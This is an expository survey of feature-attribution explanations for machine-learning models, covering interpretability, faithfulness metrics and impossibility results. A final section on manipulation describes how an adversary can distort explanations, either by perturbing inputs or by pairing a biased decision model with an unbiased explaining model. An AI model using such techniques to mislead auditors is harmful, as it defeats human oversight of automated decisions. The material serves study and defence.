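# What feature-attribution explanations should achieve: interpretability, faithfulness and resistance to manipulation

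## Interpretability: what a person can take from an attribution

### Two senses of the word

A feature attribution gives each of a model's inputs a score for its part in a single prediction. Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application, and the attribution gives −0.4 to the applicant's debt ratio, −0.2 to two late payments and close to zero to everything else. Researchers have used the word "interpretable" in two senses, and whether these scores make the model interpretable depends on the sense.

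In the wide sense, interpretability covers the whole aim of making a model understandable. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) reviewed researchers' reasons for wanting interpretable models, including trust, causal insight, transfer to new settings, useful information and fairness, and found no agreed definition of the term. Lipton thought that in all these cases people ask for interpretability because the quantity that training optimises, usually predictive accuracy, leaves out something they care about. He divided the technical proposals into transparency, which concerns how the model works, and post-hoc explanation, which draws further information from a finished model, often without describing its mechanism. Feature attributions are mostly post-hoc, and Lipton's own examples include saliency maps, the heat maps that mark influential pixels in an image. Writing about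 the European "right to explanation", he left open how anyone could prove that such an explanation is correct and not merely appeasing.

In the narrow sense, interpretability is how well a person can read and use an explanation. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) define it similarly, as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". They list fairness, privacy, reliability and robustness as separate properties that one may want from a system, and they value interpretability as a way to check those properties when they lack a formal definition. (By robustness they mean that the model performs steadily when its inputs vary. They do not discuss the stability of explanations.) An explanation can only be used for such checks if it is true to the model, so this purpose requires faithfulness even though the definition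 does not include it.

An explanation can easily be interpretable in the narrow sense but not the wide one. For example, a system that printed "debt ratio too high" on every refusal would be perfectly readable, but it would not be interpretable in the wide sense at all.

### Complexity, plausibility, simulatability

Even the narrow sense bundles several properties that people measure in different ways.

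Complexity is the easiest to put into a formula. Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, define it as the mental effort a user must spend on an explanation, and then concede that the computable versions come down to various notions of size. For an attribution e = (e₁, …, e_d) over d features, the plainest measure is the number of scores that differ from zero, written ‖e‖₀. Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, use the l1 norm instead,

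‖e‖₁ = |e₁| + |e₂| + … + |e_d|,

because an optimiser can handle it efficiently. Penalising it while searching for an explanation tends to drive small scores to zero. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, divide the l1 norm by the l2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared scores. That ratio equals 1 when a single feature carries everything and √d when all features carry the same weight.

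Three invented attributions of the same prediction show how much the choice matters:

| Attribution | Scores | Non-zero scores | l1 norm | l1 / l2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0, 0 | 3 | 1 | 1.47 |
| B | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 5 | 1 | 2.24 |
| C | 0.96, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 5 | 1 | 1.04 |

The l1 norm cannot separate them, and such ties can also arise with real attribution methods. Shapley values, a widely used attribution method from game theory, start from the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for a baseline, a reference input such as an average applicant. They divide this among the features, so that the scores add up to exactly that difference. Whenever all the scores have the same sign, the l1 norm equals the size of that difference, however the method divides it. The l1 norm is therefore a poor measure for comparing two finished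 explanations, though it is a sensible penalty to use when building one. The plain count does not separate B from C, although most readers would find five reasons in B and one in C.

None of these formulas measures effort. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed counting "cognitive chunks", the basic units of an explanation, and asked what those units are in a given case. A clinician may take in "neurological disorder" as one unit where a layperson sees a dozen diagnoses. A prototype, a typical example shown as an explanation, holds far more information than a single feature, so it is unclear whether people can handle similar numbers of each. They also insisted that sparsity should stand in for interpretability only after experiments with people have validated it.

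Plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks, whether or not it is faithful. It depends on what the viewer already believes. Viewers expect a heat map for the label "dog" to cover the dog's face, so one that covers the snow behind the dog looks wrong to them, even if the model used the snow.

Simulatability requires a person to predict what the model does, not just judge how an explanation looks. Lipton applied the term to whole models, which are simulatable if someone can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. By that standard, a linear model with thousands of terms may be less transparent than a compact neural network. Later work tested explanations instead of whole models. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's forward simulation, a participant sees an input and an explanation and must say what the model's output was, regardless of the true answer.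 In their counterfactual version, the participant also sees the output and must say what would have to change for the model to decide otherwise. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes a slightly different counterfactual test, due to Hase and Bansal, in which the participant studies one case with its explanation and then predicts the model's behaviour on an altered version of that case.

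The altered-case test suits attributions better because the forward test can leak the prediction. If signed scores add up to the prediction, a participant can sum them without understanding the model. This shortcut is not available on a new case, where attributions lose much of their benefit. Subhash and colleagues point out that a list of attributions, unlike a rule or a small surrogate model, does not itself provide a way to get from an input to an output. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* reports a consistent result from comparisons by Hong and Roth, in which a language model's own step-by-step rationales supported counterfactual simulation much better than feature attributions put into words.

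Researchers disagree about how simulatability relates to faithfulness. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) repeats the view that simulatability is a special case of faithfulness in which the predictor must be a human or a language-model judge. But people can predict well for reasons that have little to do with what the explanation got right, as one of the experiments below found.

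### Do people use only the top few features?

If readers ignore all but the first few features in an attribution, most of a long list is of no use to them, and errors far down it do little harm. Research on the stability of explanations often assumes that they do. *Robust Ranking Explanations* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2023) states that "most humans can only interpret the top few salient features". *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2022) uses the overlap between two sets of top-scoring features to represent human perception. The abstract of *Training for Stable Explanation for Free*, from the same group (NeurIPS 2024), criticizes the usual distance measures for diverging from that perception.

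The 2022 and 2023 papers both cite Saaty and Ozdemir (2003), *Why the magic number seven plus or minus two*, for the claim about human limits, but that article is about the analytic hierarchy process, a method for making decisions by comparing options two at a time. A person judges how many times more important each option is than each other option, which takes 21 judgments for seven options and 28 for eight. These judgments can contradict one another. For example, a person might rate A twice as important as B and B twice as important as C, but rate A and C equal. The method includes an index that measures the amount of contradiction.

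Özdemir (2017), in *Seven*, a memorial essay for Saaty, retells the argument. The inconsistency expected from random judgments rises with the number of options, but by smaller and smaller steps. It is 1.25 for six options, 1.35 for seven and 1.40 for eight. Past seven, each step is below 0.10. According to the argument, changes that small don't let people find and correct the faulty judgment, so they should compare at most seven elements. The threshold of 0.10 comes from a rule of thumb about orders of magnitude.

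The number seven here follows from a table of random inconsistencies and a rule about which differences people notice. The argument does not involve people reading explanations of a model, and little of it applies to them, because the attribution method gives them the scores and they have no pairwise judgments to keep consistent.

Saaty and Ozdemir started from the psychologist George Miller's 1956 conjecture that people can process about seven interacting items at once, plus or minus two. Later estimates are lower. *Conversational Browsing* (2020), a study of information-seeking dialogue, cites research that puts the capacity of working memory near four objects. These figures concern what people can hold in mind, but a bar chart stays on the screen, so its reader can look back at it. No one has settled the equivalent number for explanations. *Overlooked and Underutilized* (2026), a paper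 on prototype explanations for tabular data, lists finding a counterpart to Miller's rule among the tasks for future experiments with people.

The experiments in *Robust Ranking Explanations* do not keep to any such limit. Chen and colleagues protect the top 8 features for tabular data, the top 50 for handwritten digits and brain networks, and the top 100 for small colour photographs. Whether people can attend to eight features is arguable, but nobody reads a hundred pixels one by one. A viewer perhaps takes in two or three regions, which are chunks in Doshi-Velez and Kim's sense, so a limit on attention does little to determine how many pixels matter. Attention is plausibly limited, but the sources cited for the premise do not establish where the limit falls for an attribution, or that people disregard what lies beyond it.

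### Short lists in US credit law

Lenders in the United States have worked with short lists of reasons for decades. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles rejected applicants to a statement of the specific, principal reasons for the decision. The official commentary on the regulation sets no fixed number, but it has long advised that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. The figure of four is an administrative judgment about what a layperson can use, and the commentary cites no experiment to support it. A lender who follows this advice in effect gives the applicant a top-k set, the k features with the highest scores, with k no larger than four.

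Other parts of the commentary put faithfulness ahead of plausibility. When a lender uses a scoring system, the reasons it gives must be factors the system actually scored, and it may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. This applies even when the applicant will not see how the factor relates to creditworthiness; the commentary's example is the age of a car.

The commentary also doesn't require a particular method of selection, but it describes two acceptable ones. A lender may pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or those on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants. In attribution terms, these averages are two baselines, and they can produce different lists for the same refusal. A short list is easier to read, but it makes the choice of baseline matter more, because a factor that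 drops from fourth place to fifth is left out of the letter.

### Experiments with people

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) tests most directly whether fewer features help. In preregistered experiments with a total of 3,800 participants, people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. The researchers varied whether the model used two or eight features and whether participants could see its coefficients. Participants who saw the two-feature model's coefficients were better at predicting its output, but they did not follow its predictions more closely. People who could see a model's coefficients were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to take in.

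This result supports keeping explanations short, with two limitations. The participants saw an entire linear model, which gave them a rule that held for every apartment, whereas an attribution covers only one prediction. The benefit was also in simulating the model, which users seldom have to do.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues had 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, carry out 3,735 case reviews over five datasets, one of them made up of real financial transactions. The researchers compared eight variants of Shapley values with a condition that had no explanation, and kept the screen layout the same throughout. The variants differ in what they substitute for a feature when they treat it as absent. For each case, the reviewer chose "risk" or "no risk", rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and marked the explanation as clear or confusing.

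No variant improved the reviewers' objective performance, but explanations did raise their confidence. The researchers read this as a warning of automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine more than its record warrants. The usual computed scores, including sparsity and faithfulness, did not predict which explanations people would find clear or useful. Several of the researchers work for Feedzai, a company that sells fraud detection, but a finding that explanations do not improve decisions is unlikely to help it sell its product. A larger concern is that the 3,735 reviews came from 37 people, so they are better evidence about cases than about differences between people, even with a statistical model that allows for the individual reviewer.

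In their computed comparisons, the Shapley variants that concentrated their scores on fewer features were also more sensitive to small changes in the input. A designer who shortens an explanation to help the reader may therefore make it less stable, though the comparisons covered only Shapley variants.

The evidence for images is older and harder to interpret. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin and colleagues (2022) ran experiments in which 1,150 participants studied saliency maps together with a classifier's outputs, then predicted its output on new images. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, report that measures of correctness (faithfulness) had no clear link with how well people predicted, and that on some datasets people predicted worse with more correct explanations. Tadesse and colleagues conclude from the same experiments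 that smooth explanations, which give neighbouring pixels similar scores, serve people better than faithful ones when the task is to detect a model's bias. That conclusion goes further than the design supports because, as Baer and colleagues object, the methods also differed in appearance, sparsity and complexity, any of which could have produced the result. They raise a similar objection to a comparison of three saliency methods by Kares and colleagues, in which the best method depended on whether it was judged by self-reports, objective tasks or computed metrics.

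Other experiments deliberately varied the correctness of explanations, but only between right and wrong. Morrison and colleagues had people identify birds with an AI's help and found that incorrect explanations lowered accuracy, especially among non-experts. Because the participants were naming the birds themselves, the drop may reflect misplaced reliance on the AI and is weak evidence of whether anyone understood the AI.

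Nofshin and colleagues (2024) asked which property of an explanation suits which task. In *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, they tested explanations on simulated users and then checked the predictions in studies with real ones. According to Tadesse and colleagues, people who audited a model for compliance did better with faithful explanations, however complex, because a small breach can hide in a detail. People who reasoned about what-if cases did better with robust explanations, which change little between similar inputs. Tadesse and colleagues suggest that this is because answering a what-if question means applying a model's behaviour to a new case, where an explanation that follows the general trend can be more useful than one that follows every local variation. Robustness therefore helps the reader in that task even when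 no one is trying to manipulate the explanation. It matters because users tend to assume, as Subhash and colleagues observe, that an explanation for one input also holds for inputs they see as similar.

Baer and colleagues then ran a controlled test, which the image studies had lacked. They built artificial time series and a simulated classifier, so they knew exactly which stretch of the series determined each decision. Over each plot they laid a heat map in the style of a feature attribution, which overlapped with the true stretch by 100, 85, 70 or 55 per cent. Each of the 200 participants saw only one level of overlap. They practised on 20 cases, seeing the classifier's answer after each guess, and then predicted its answer on 20 more without feedback. They had no prior knowledge of the shapes to rely on.

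Participants predicted less accurately when the heat maps were 70 or 55 per cent correct than when they were fully correct, but they did no worse at 55 than at 70. The comparison between 85 and 100 per cent was inconclusive. These results suggest a threshold, though the data don't show where it lies. Lower correctness reduced the number of participants who learned the task at all, rather than making everyone slightly worse. Even with fully correct heat maps, only some participants predicted well above chance. The study varied the location of the highlighting but not the number of features it covered, so it did not test the premise about the top few features.

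Some participants predicted the classifier's decisions accurately but described the wrong pattern when the researchers asked what it had used. Passing a simulation test therefore does not guarantee a correct idea of the model. Participants' own ratings were also unreliable, because they tracked actual accuracy only in the group whose heat maps were fully correct. A user outside the laboratory cannot know whether her heat maps are fully correct.

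## Faithfulness: whether an attribution is true to the model

### Heat maps that ignore the model

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes. An explanation that people read easily and trust may still be unfaithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) illustrates this with an invented system that explains a document classifier's labels by laying a heat map over the text. The system highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Readers believe the maps that look sensible, so they accept the right labels, doubt the wrong ones, and make better decisions. Yet no map contains any information about why the classifier chose its label. Nobody could build this system without already knowing the right labels, but any correlation between how sensible the explanations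 look and how accurate the model is would have some of the same effect.

An edge detector is a simple filter that draws a line wherever brightness changes sharply in a picture, without using a classifier. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, compared its output with the saliency maps of a trained image classifier and found that some of the maps looked strikingly similar to it. A viewer who sees the outline of a bird in a saliency map may conclude that the model recognised the bird by its shape, when the outline could have come from the photograph alone.

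Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should play no part in measuring faithfulness, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg also exclude correct answers supplied by people, because wrong predictions need explaining as much as right ones, and such answers bring in what the model should have done. In their worst case, a judge reads a prediction of reoffending with a convincing but unfaithful explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

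### Faithfulness in formulas

Researchers have turned the definition into several measures. Let f(x) be the model's output for an input x with d features, and let e = (e₁, …, e_d) be an attribution.

The simplest version of faithfulness requires the attribution e to equal the gradient ∇f(x), whose entries give the rate at which the output changes with each feature. The error is the distance ‖e − ∇f(x)‖.

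A second version compares functions. It treats the scores as the slopes of a linear model around x,

g(x′) = f(x) + e · (x′ − x),

and averages the difference between g(x′) and f(x′) over a set of nearby inputs x′. The attribution does not contain this linear rule, so whoever runs the test has to supply it.

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, generalise the idea to large changes. They draw a perturbation I at random, subtract it from the input, and compare the drop in output that the attribution predicts with the drop that occurs:

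infidelity(e) = average over I of ( I · e − (f(x) − f(x − I)) )².

Lower infidelity is better. The perturbation can replace a single feature with a baseline value, replace many at once, or add noise to the baseline. *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues, 2024) also describes a version that uses the correlation between the predicted and actual drops in the model's output instead of their squared difference. Multiplying every score by ten can make the infidelity much worse but leaves the correlation unchanged, so the correlation measures only the relative sizes of the scores.

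Removal tests need only the ranking. Let T be the top-k set. Then

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without T),

sufficiency = f(x) − f(T alone).

If T contains the features that mattered, removing it should lower the output a lot, and keeping only T should lower it very little. A faithful attribution therefore has a high comprehensiveness score and a low sufficiency score. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for text classifiers, uses both measures. Its comprehensiveness score keeps its sign, so it is negative when deleting the supposedly important words makes the model more confident. Subhash and colleagues take the absolute value, which would count such a failure as a success. Another test removes features from the highest score down until the model's decision flips, and records the fraction removed. A smaller fraction is better.

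### Two attributions of one refusal

These measures can disagree about the same pair of explanations. Suppose a bank's model scores three warning signs, each between 0 (absent) and 1 (fully present): a high debt ratio x₁, late payments x₂ and a short employment record x₃. The refusal score is

f(x) = 0.7 (x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂) + 0.2 x₃,

and the bank refuses anyone above 0.5. Either of the first two signs adds 0.7, but the second adds nothing once the other is fully present. An applicant with all three signs scores 0.9, and the baseline, with no signs, scores 0.

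The gradient for this applicant is (0, 0, 0.2). Its first entry is 0.7 (1 − x₂), which is zero because the late payments alone supply the 0.7. The Shapley values are (0.35, 0.35, 0.2), because the first two features are interchangeable and split the 0.7 equally.

| Measure | Gradient | Shapley values | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the gradient | 0 | 0.49 | Gradient |
| Error of the linear model at (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) | 0.007 | 0.063 | Gradient |
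| Infidelity, removing one random feature | 0 | 0.08 | Gradient |
| Infidelity, removing all features together | 0.49 | 0 | Shapley |
| Comprehensiveness, k = 1 | 0.2 | 0 | Gradient |
| Sufficiency, k = 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | Shapley |
| Comprehensiveness, k = 2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | Shapley |
| Sufficiency, k = 2 | 0 | 0.2 | Gradient |
| Fraction removed before the refusal flips | 3/3 | 2/3 | Shapley |

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency rank the two attributions in opposite orders at k = 1, and both rankings reverse at k = 2. Subhash and colleagues describe a common way to avoid choosing a single arbitrary k, which is to average over several values. Averaging over k = 1 and k = 2 ranks the Shapley values first on both tests here, but hides how the rankings depended on k.

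Both attributions are correct. The gradient shows that a slight improvement in the debt ratio alone would not lower this applicant's score, and the Shapley values divide up the 0.9 difference between this applicant's score and that of someone with no warning signs. But the gradient misleads a reader who wants to know what caused the refusal, because it is zero for the two signs that did most to cause it. Researchers call this saturation, which means that the output has stopped responding to a feature that helped to raise it.

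The choice of perturbation can determine which attribution gets the best infidelity score. Yeh and colleagues prove that the gradient is the best attribution when the perturbation is a vanishingly small change to one feature. When the perturbation removes one feature, the best attribution, after multiplication by the input, is occlusion, which scores each feature by how much the output drops when only that feature is removed. With a particular random choice of subsets to remove, the best attribution, again multiplied by the input, gives the Shapley values. An infidelity score is therefore informative only if the perturbations resemble changes that the user cares about. This limitation also applies to methods that optimise the score. Decker and colleagues combine several attributions into a weighted average, with weights that minimise infidelity, and prove that its infidelity is no higher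 than the average of the individual infidelities under the same weights. That guarantee covers only the perturbations they chose.

### Missing answers and unnatural inputs

Researchers use many indirect measures of faithfulness because there is usually no known correct attribution for a trained neural network. Decker and colleagues call this the main difficulty in evaluation, and add that popular methods often give substantially different attributions for the same prediction. Baer and colleagues avoided the problem by simulating their classifier, but this is not possible with a model trained for another purpose.

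Removal tests don't need a correct answer to compare against, but they create inputs unlike anything in the training data. *Discriminative Feature Attributions* (Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2023) gives the example of a model that tells cows from camels. To check that the sky in a camel photograph is irrelevant, an evaluator paints it a uniform grey. The training data had no photographs like this, so the model's output may change sharply even if it never used the sky, and the test would then count the sky as important. Similarly, a large drop in the output after removing the camel's hump may occur because the model relied on the hump, or only because the hole made the image unfamiliar.

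There are several ways to reduce this problem, and each has a drawback. A generative model can fill the gap with realistic sky, but generative models have their own biases and are hard to interpret. Yeh and colleagues remove square patches instead of scattered pixels, because the neighbours of a missing pixel still carry most of its information. This deals with redundancy but does not make the picture more natural. Hooker and colleagues retrain a model on the data after removal, so that gaps are no longer unfamiliar to it. Bhalla and colleagues report that Hooker's group found most gradient-based methods no better than random. But the retrained model may rely on features that the original ignored, so the result depends partly on what the data contain.

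Bhalla and colleagues adapt the model until erasing irrelevant regions no longer affects its predictions, and then explain the adapted model. They also define the correct attribution as the smallest set of features that contains all the input's information about the label, provided that the remaining features contain none. They prove that an attribution can recover this set, but the proof assumes a model that predicts as well as the data allow. It also excludes redundancy, where two features are each enough to determine the label. The definition is useful on artificial images, where the researchers know what they put in. It is a weaker guide to a flawed model because it describes the data, while an auditor is looking for the model's reliance on the wrong features.

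### Text classifiers and language models

For text, each word or word fragment (a token) is a feature, and removing it means deleting it or putting a neutral token in its place. DeYoung and colleagues assembled a benchmark of seven datasets in which people had marked the passages that support each correct label. The average input length ranges from 16 tokens for sentence pairs to 4,761 for clinical trial reports. The benchmark scores agreement with the human markings (plausibility) separately from comprehensiveness and sufficiency (faithfulness), so a model can do well on the first and badly on the second. The researchers call the best way to measure faithfulness an open question and present their two measures as a start.

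Many early attributions for text used attention weights, which set how much of each position a network mixes into its next calculation. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) compared how often the network's decision flipped when they set the largest attention weight to zero and when they instead zeroed a randomly chosen one. The largest weight usually mattered more. In many cases, however, neither removal changed the decision, even though these networks often attended over ten sentences or fewer. Attention may have been unfaithful, or several sentences may have supported the same answer, as the two interchangeable signs do in the loan example, and the test cannot distinguish between these explanations.

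DeYoung and colleagues suggest a reason to distrust attention weights in general. By the time a network applies them, each position already holds information from the surrounding words, so a high weight on a position may not be a high weight on the word at that position. The objection applies at least as strongly to large language models, which stack many layers of attention. In one alternative, a first model selects a passage and a second model receives only that passage. DeYoung and colleagues describe such explanations as faithful by construction. That holds for the second model, which cannot use words it never received, but the passage doesn't explain why the first model selected it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that researchers should test claims of faithfulness by construction like any other claim.

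A model that writes text outputs a sequence of tokens rather than one class, so the evaluator has to decide whether f(x) is the probability of the next token, of a particular word in the answer or of the whole answer. The same prompt can have a different faithful attribution for each. Long prompts also tend to repeat facts, so deleting one mention may change nothing. Attributions did poorly in Hong and Roth's simulation tests, but that does not prove them unfaithful, because faithful scores may still be a poor guide to the model's output on an altered prompt.

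### The randomisation tests

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether an attribution depends on the model at all, rather than whether it is correct. Their model parameter test replaces the learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output to the input, and compares the new saliency map with the original. Their data test trains a second model of the same design on randomly shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95 per cent of them, then compares the two models' maps. A map that stays the same under either change cannot help anyone debug the model or learn how it relates images to labels.

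Plain gradients passed both tests, as did Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse map from the network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that discards negative values as it works back through the network. Its maps hardly changed when the researchers randomised the weights. They did change on shuffled labels, but still marked most of the digit as relevant. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the maps from guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM, also failed.

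Integrated gradients, which add up the gradient along a path from a baseline to the input, gave a mixed result. After the researchers randomised several blocks of layers, the map looked little different, with the outline of the bird still visible, and the rank correlation between the absolute scores stayed high. With the signs included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The method multiplies the gradient by the difference between the input and the baseline, so the input image stays visible in the map whatever the weights are.

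These 2018 experiments used image classifiers of that period, but the tests remain in use. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied both tests to systems that locate objects in a picture. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, warns that methods that score better on other measures can still be independent of the model's parameters and training data.

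The main challenge came from *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), which found that the outcome of the weight test depends on the images. Its experiments used pictures containing a digit and a shape, with one model trained to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation highlighted the object each model was trained to name, and its maps looked different from those of a random network. Guided backpropagation and plain gradients both passed the modified tests, so the tests gave no reason to prefer either. When a picture contains only one object, a faithful map and an edge detector may both outline it, so a failure on such pictures is hard to interpret.

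Passing a randomisation test is also weak evidence of faithfulness. A program that used the model's weights to seed a random pattern would pass, because its map would change completely whenever the weights changed, but the map would explain nothing. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) ran the layer-by-layer test on a new image classifier and found low rank correlations after randomisation, though the ordinary (Pearson) correlations were higher. It concluded that the highlighted regions are what the model sees, but the result supports only the smaller claim that the maps depend on the weights.

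### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Some popular attribution methods have mathematical guarantees, which many users take as a reason to trust them. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in *PNAS* in 2024) shows that two of these guarantees, completeness and linearity, do not protect users against serious errors. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. Shapley values and integrated gradients have both properties.

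The theorem concerns a user who sees the attribution for one input and must choose between two descriptions of how the model behaves nearby. One might be that raising a feature raises the output, the other that it lowers it. Specificity is the chance that the user keeps the first description when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance that she rejects it when the second is true. Both refer to the worst case over all models that fit the description. Someone who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin gets 0.5 for each. The theorem states that with any complete and linear method,

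specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1,

which is no better than guessing.

It rests on two assumptions. The first is that the feature can vary around the input and the baseline puts some weight outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. The second is that the class of possible models is rich enough to contain functions that behave in any given way inside that neighbourhood and continue outside it in two linear pieces. Moderately sized neural networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones on unchanged, can represent such functions.

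The one-feature case shows how the proof works. If the input is 1 and the baseline is 0, completeness fixes the score at f(1) − f(0). Suppose one model is f(t) = t, and another rises as 4t up to t = ½ and then falls as 3 − 2t. Both go from 0 to 1, so both get a score of 1, but near the input the first is rising and the second is falling. With more features, the proof uses models that respond to only one of them, and linearity reduces the problem to the one-feature case. If the baseline is a whole distribution, the proof adjusts the slopes of the pieces outside the neighbourhood of the input until the average output has the required value. Therefore, for any behaviour near the input and any score, some model in the class has both.

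Raising a feature with a positive score therefore may not raise the output, and a feature with a score of zero may still affect it. The refused applicant's debt ratio has a Shapley value of 0.35, but if she paid off the debt and changed nothing else, the model's score for her would stay at 0.9. For this reason, Bilodeau and colleagues object to a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero as a sign that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival.

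Specificity and sensitivity refer to the worst model in the class, so the theorem does not show that these methods usually fail. Jacovi and Goldberg had already criticised proofs by counterexample. They argued that any explanation simplifies the model and so must be wrong somewhere, and that researchers should instead ask how faithful it is for particular models, tasks and regions of the input. Bilodeau and colleagues partly answer this question for a family of simple curves, f(t) = atⁿ − t with a drawn at random. They prove that, under a condition on the baseline, the score has the wrong sign between 25 and 50 per cent of the time.

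They also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range, recorded how the output responded, and checked whether the attribution could have predicted that response. Shapley values and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. On tabular data, gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better. On images, every method was near chance, but each feature was a single pixel, and few people use a heat map to learn the effect of one pixel.

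Several things remain possible. If the model is linear, all the usual methods recover its behaviour. For sufficiently small changes, the gradient reliably separates features that affect the output from those that don't. Users may also know more about the model than the theorem assumes. And a user with a definite question can put it to the model directly, by changing the feature and seeing what happens. If the output can change by at most L times as much as the input, then n random trials within a distance δ detect an effect of size ε with a probability of at least

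1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ,

and never raise a false alarm. With L = 1, a 5 per cent change in the feature and an effect of 1 per cent, five trials give a probability of about 92 per cent. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues put it at roughly 20,000 trials for over 90 per cent.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable across equally good models, and complete. Complete here means that the ranking orders every pair of features, not that scores add up. The argument starts from the Rashomon property, the existence of equally good models that rely on different features. Suppose that income and house price carry nearly the same information, and that one model relies mainly on income while another, just as accurate, relies mainly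 on house price. A ranking faithful to the first model must put income higher, and a ranking faithful to the second must put house price higher. A stable ranking would have to be the same for both models, and a complete one could not leave the two features tied.

Researchers can avoid the contradiction by accepting ties or by explaining only the one model in use. How much the problem matters in practice depends on how much equally good models differ. For gradient-boosted trees, a common type of model for tabular data, *The Attribution Impossibility* derives an attribution ratio of 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the features. The ratio is about 5.3 at ρ = 0.9. A proof-checking program verified the derivation, but the formula needed an extra factor to match the experiments.

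## Resistance to manipulation: who can distort an attribution, and why it is possible

An attribution can be easy to read and accurate about the model at one input, yet change completely when someone alters that input by an amount too small to see. Adversarial resistance is robustness to changes chosen to distort the explanation. An attribution's resistance depends on who is trying to distort it and what they can change.

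### What an adversary can change, knows and wants

A threat model describes the adversary that a system should withstand. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on explanations, Noppel and Wressnegger write the adversary's task as an optimisation problem. She uses what she knows to choose the manipulation that best serves her aim within certain constraints.

Someone who wants to distort an attribution may control the input, the model or the whole system that returns predictions and explanations. In lending, an applicant controls some of the figures on her form, while the bank controls the model and the software that writes the refusal letter. The bank could therefore make its decisions with a biased model and take its explanations from an unbiased one whose predictions usually match. Heo and colleagues (2019) and Slack and colleagues (2020) showed that people who control the model or the system can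 make its explanations misleading while keeping its predictions largely the same.

An adversary may have complete knowledge of the model's weights, its architecture and the settings of the explanation method, or she may only be able to submit inputs and read the outputs. She may want to change the explanation but keep the prediction, change the prediction but keep the explanation, or change both. For example, someone who has caused a wrong diagnosis may want to keep the explanation so that the heat map looks normal. An adversary who wants to change the explanation may accept any different one (an untargeted attack) or want a particular one (a targeted attack).

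The constraints limit what an attack may change. For an attack on the input, the perturbation usually has to be small, and sometimes it also has to fit inside a patch or work on every input. For an attack on the model, the altered model must have nearly the same accuracy as the original or make nearly the same individual predictions. Matching individual predictions is the stricter condition, because two models that are each 95 per cent accurate can disagree on up to 10 per cent of cases.

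Noppel and Wressnegger found that researchers use the term "attributional robustness" for different guarantees. One is that the explanation changes by at most K times the distance between two inputs. Another is that it changes by no more than a fixed amount when the inputs are within a distance δ of each other and belong to the same class. The first guarantee implies a fixed limit of Kδ, but the converse doesn't hold, because an explanation can change abruptly and still stay under a fixed limit.

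### The input-side problem

Most of the research concerns an adversary who changes the input and keeps the prediction. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, which appeared at a conference in 2019, gave the problem its standard form. Let e(x) be the attribution at input x, and let D measure how far two attributions differ. The adversary looks for a perturbation δ that

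maximises D( e(x), e(x + δ) )

subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every feature i, and class(x + δ) = class(x).

The budget ε limits the change to any one feature. With the usual pixel range of 0 to 255, a budget of 8 lets each value change by up to about 3 per cent of the range. D can measure how far the centre of the heat map moves, how much of the total score falls in a region the adversary has picked, or how much the scores of the top features drop.

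The attacker can solve the problem in small steps. Each step moves the input in the direction that increases D fastest, then pulls back any feature that has changed by more than the allowed amount. Ghorbani and colleagues took 300 steps and kept the image with the largest D among those that the network still put in the original class.

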